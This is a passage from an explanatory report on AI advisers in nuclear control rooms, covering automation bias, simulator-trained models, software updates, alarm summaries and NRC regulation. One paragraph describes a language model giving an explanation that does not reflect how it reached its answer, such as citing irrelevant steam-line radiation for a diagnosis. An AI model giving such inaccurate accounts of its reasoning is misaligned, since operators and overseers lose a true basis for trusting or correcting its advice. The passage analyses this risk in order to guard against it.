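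Software such as AutoGraph raises the same concern as other automated procedures, that the crew loses its chance to object before an action. The routine-failure trade-off also applies in principle, since AutoGraph carries out the action, the last stage of the task. As with other automation, it is uncertain whether licensed crews would suffer from this trade-off.

Bainbridge's argument about skill may apply first to engineers and procedure writers. The people who now check AI drafts learned to write such documents themselves, but their successors may learn mostly by checking drafts. Plants are adopting these tools partly because experienced staff are scarce.

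### What machine learning changes

A learned rule is most reliable for cases that resemble the examples it was learned from. Suppose a program has learned to distinguish ten faults and gives each one a confidence percentage, with the ten adding up to 100. If an eleventh fault occurs, the program may assign 85 percent to whichever known fault looks most similar. That figure is relative to the other nine faults and doesn't show that any of the ten is present. Written rules also have gaps, but engineers can read the rules to look for them. In the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025), Le Blanc called AI a "natural progression" for some plant operations, but said developers must understand exactly what problem they are solving and apply AI in a way that suits their data.

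Serious accidents are too rare to supply many examples, so developers train AI advisers on data from simulators. Nuclearn's co-founder Jerrold Vincent called simulators "one of the richest sources of grounded, plant-specific data." But operators also train on simulators, and utilities use them to test new control rooms. If the simulator misrepresents how a certain leak develops, the adviser will learn the wrong pattern, the crew will expect it, and the validation tests will show them agreeing. The adviser then adds little as a second opinion because it shares the crew's error. Developers could reduce this risk by testing the adviser on records from real plants and on a simulator built by a different team.

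A rule-based adviser can also explain its advice by displaying the rule it applied. A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, so the explanation may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. For example, it might cite rising radiation in a steam line to justify a diagnosis that actually depended on something irrelevant. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* argues that a fluent explanation can make advice more credible even when the reasoning is weak. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible, but none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

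This matters for transparency because showing operators the reasons for an action helps only if those are the real reasons. A design like Argonne's can limit the problem if a separate tool makes the diagnosis and the language model only puts it into words. The wording could still be wrong, so operators would need to see the original diagnosis and the readings behind it.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question, because they usually choose words partly at random. Suppose an adviser gives the right diagnosis 90 percent of the time when given the same data. The chance that all six crews in a validation would get the right diagnosis is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent, so the test could easily miss the problem. Developers can reduce the randomness, and they can run the software by itself thousands of times on recorded data, which they cannot do with crews. This would measure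 how often the advice is wrong, but not how crews would use it.

Finally, vendors may update a program after the plant has validated it, and an update can make the program more accurate but the team less so. Suppose a program gets 50 of 1,000 test cases wrong, and operators have learned where it is weak, so they catch 80 percent of its errors. That leaves 10 uncaught. An update corrects 40 of the old errors but introduces 30 new ones in cases that the program used to get right. If operators still catch 80 percent of the old errors but only 20 percent of the new ones, the result is

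| | Errors by the program | Errors the operators miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50 | 10 |
| After the update | 40 | 26 |

In a hypothetical example, an update raises a program's accuracy from 95 to 96 percent, but more than twice as many errors get past the crew. A plant should therefore find out which answers an update changes as well as how many are right. Any software update can cause this problem, but it is harder to predict with machine learning because retraining can change answers that nobody meant to change.

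### Where AI could reduce known harms

Some earlier aids harmed performance by giving operators too much information or making them work to find it, and AI might help with both problems. After the hypothetical reactor trip with 150 alarms, a program could summarize the list as "normal trip, except that one emergency feedwater pump started and then failed." EPRI had good results with a similar idea, a screen that suppressed the usual alarms after a trip. A program that learned which alarms are normal under many conditions might do this without engineers writing a rule for each one.

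Like a filter, a summary may leave out the alarm that matters. A language model could also add something that no alarm indicated. The safer design would let operators trace each statement to the alarms behind it and keep the most important alarms visible in fixed places. The results from the formaldehyde plant are another reason for caution, because simple prioritization clearly helped during the alarm flood and the AI adviser did not.

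AI might also help with the keyhole effect, because an operator could ask an assistant for any combination of readings, including ones that no designer had put on the same page. In the earlier example of comparing four readings, the operator would need five steps (one request and four readings) instead of the sixteen needed with pages organized by plant system. The assistant should retrieve the values directly from the plant computer, because a language model that writes the numbers itself may get them wrong.

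Busy operators often avoid searching for displays, and may not want to type questions either. A program could show a relevant page unprompted when it detects a disturbance. This seems less risky than offering a diagnosis, since operators can dismiss an irrelevant page at a glance and still do the reasoning themselves when a page is useful. But they may come to assume that anything the program has not shown them is unimportant, which is the other form of automation bias. Pages that appear without warning could also interrupt them at a bad moment.

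Some benefits of AI do not require it to take part in operations. AutoGraph's map of the interface can show which written steps take several actions on the screen. A plant could use it to find the most awkward steps and redesign the displays.

Software might also detect when operators are losing track of the plant. In *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) used 212 reports of events at Chinese plants to model what weakens situation awareness, and identified training quality and stress as the main factors. In simulator tests with 41 people, 33 of them licensed operators, the program assessed the operators but did not advise them. Its predictions differed from the operators' own ratings of their situation awareness by about 14 percent on average.

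A program could accurately predict how operators rate their own awareness and still miss a dangerous gap in it. The Beznau supervisor who never learned of the steam line break might have rated his awareness highly, and correctly predicting that rating would not have revealed the problem. To give useful warnings, the program would have to predict whether operators' beliefs about the plant are true.

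### The regulator's approach

The NRC is rewriting its AI strategy. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports on a workshop where agency officials described their plans for 2027 and beyond. Most of the plans concerned the agency's own work, such as helping inspectors spend less time on administration and helping reviewers find information faster. The agency also wants its employees to know how to check and challenge AI output, and when human judgment must prevail.

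Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, said that when plants use AI, the agency needed to understand "what it does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail," but did not have to decide whether AI was good or bad. She said the agency was building expertise and evaluating where its regulatory approach might have to change. That approach may have to change soon, because the Energy Department is funding Prometheus, a three-year project to speed up work on nuclear plants, from manufacturing and licensing to operations. The project has received $60 million in federal money so far.

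An AI adviser in a control room would still be an operator aid, so reviewers could start with the NRC's existing human factors guidance. If the adviser uses machine learning, they would also need to know what data it was trained on, how much its answers vary and what happens after an update.

The agency has less evidence for judging how such an adviser would affect a crew. In the preface to a 2022 series of simulator studies, the NRC acknowledged that much of the basis for its human factors guidance came from other fields, such as aviation and defense, or from qualitative reports of plant experience, and that only a limited amount came from experiments in a nuclear setting. It used simplified simulators partly to fill that gap. The same simulators could provide evidence about AI advisers if the experiments included licensed operators and advice that was sometimes wrong.
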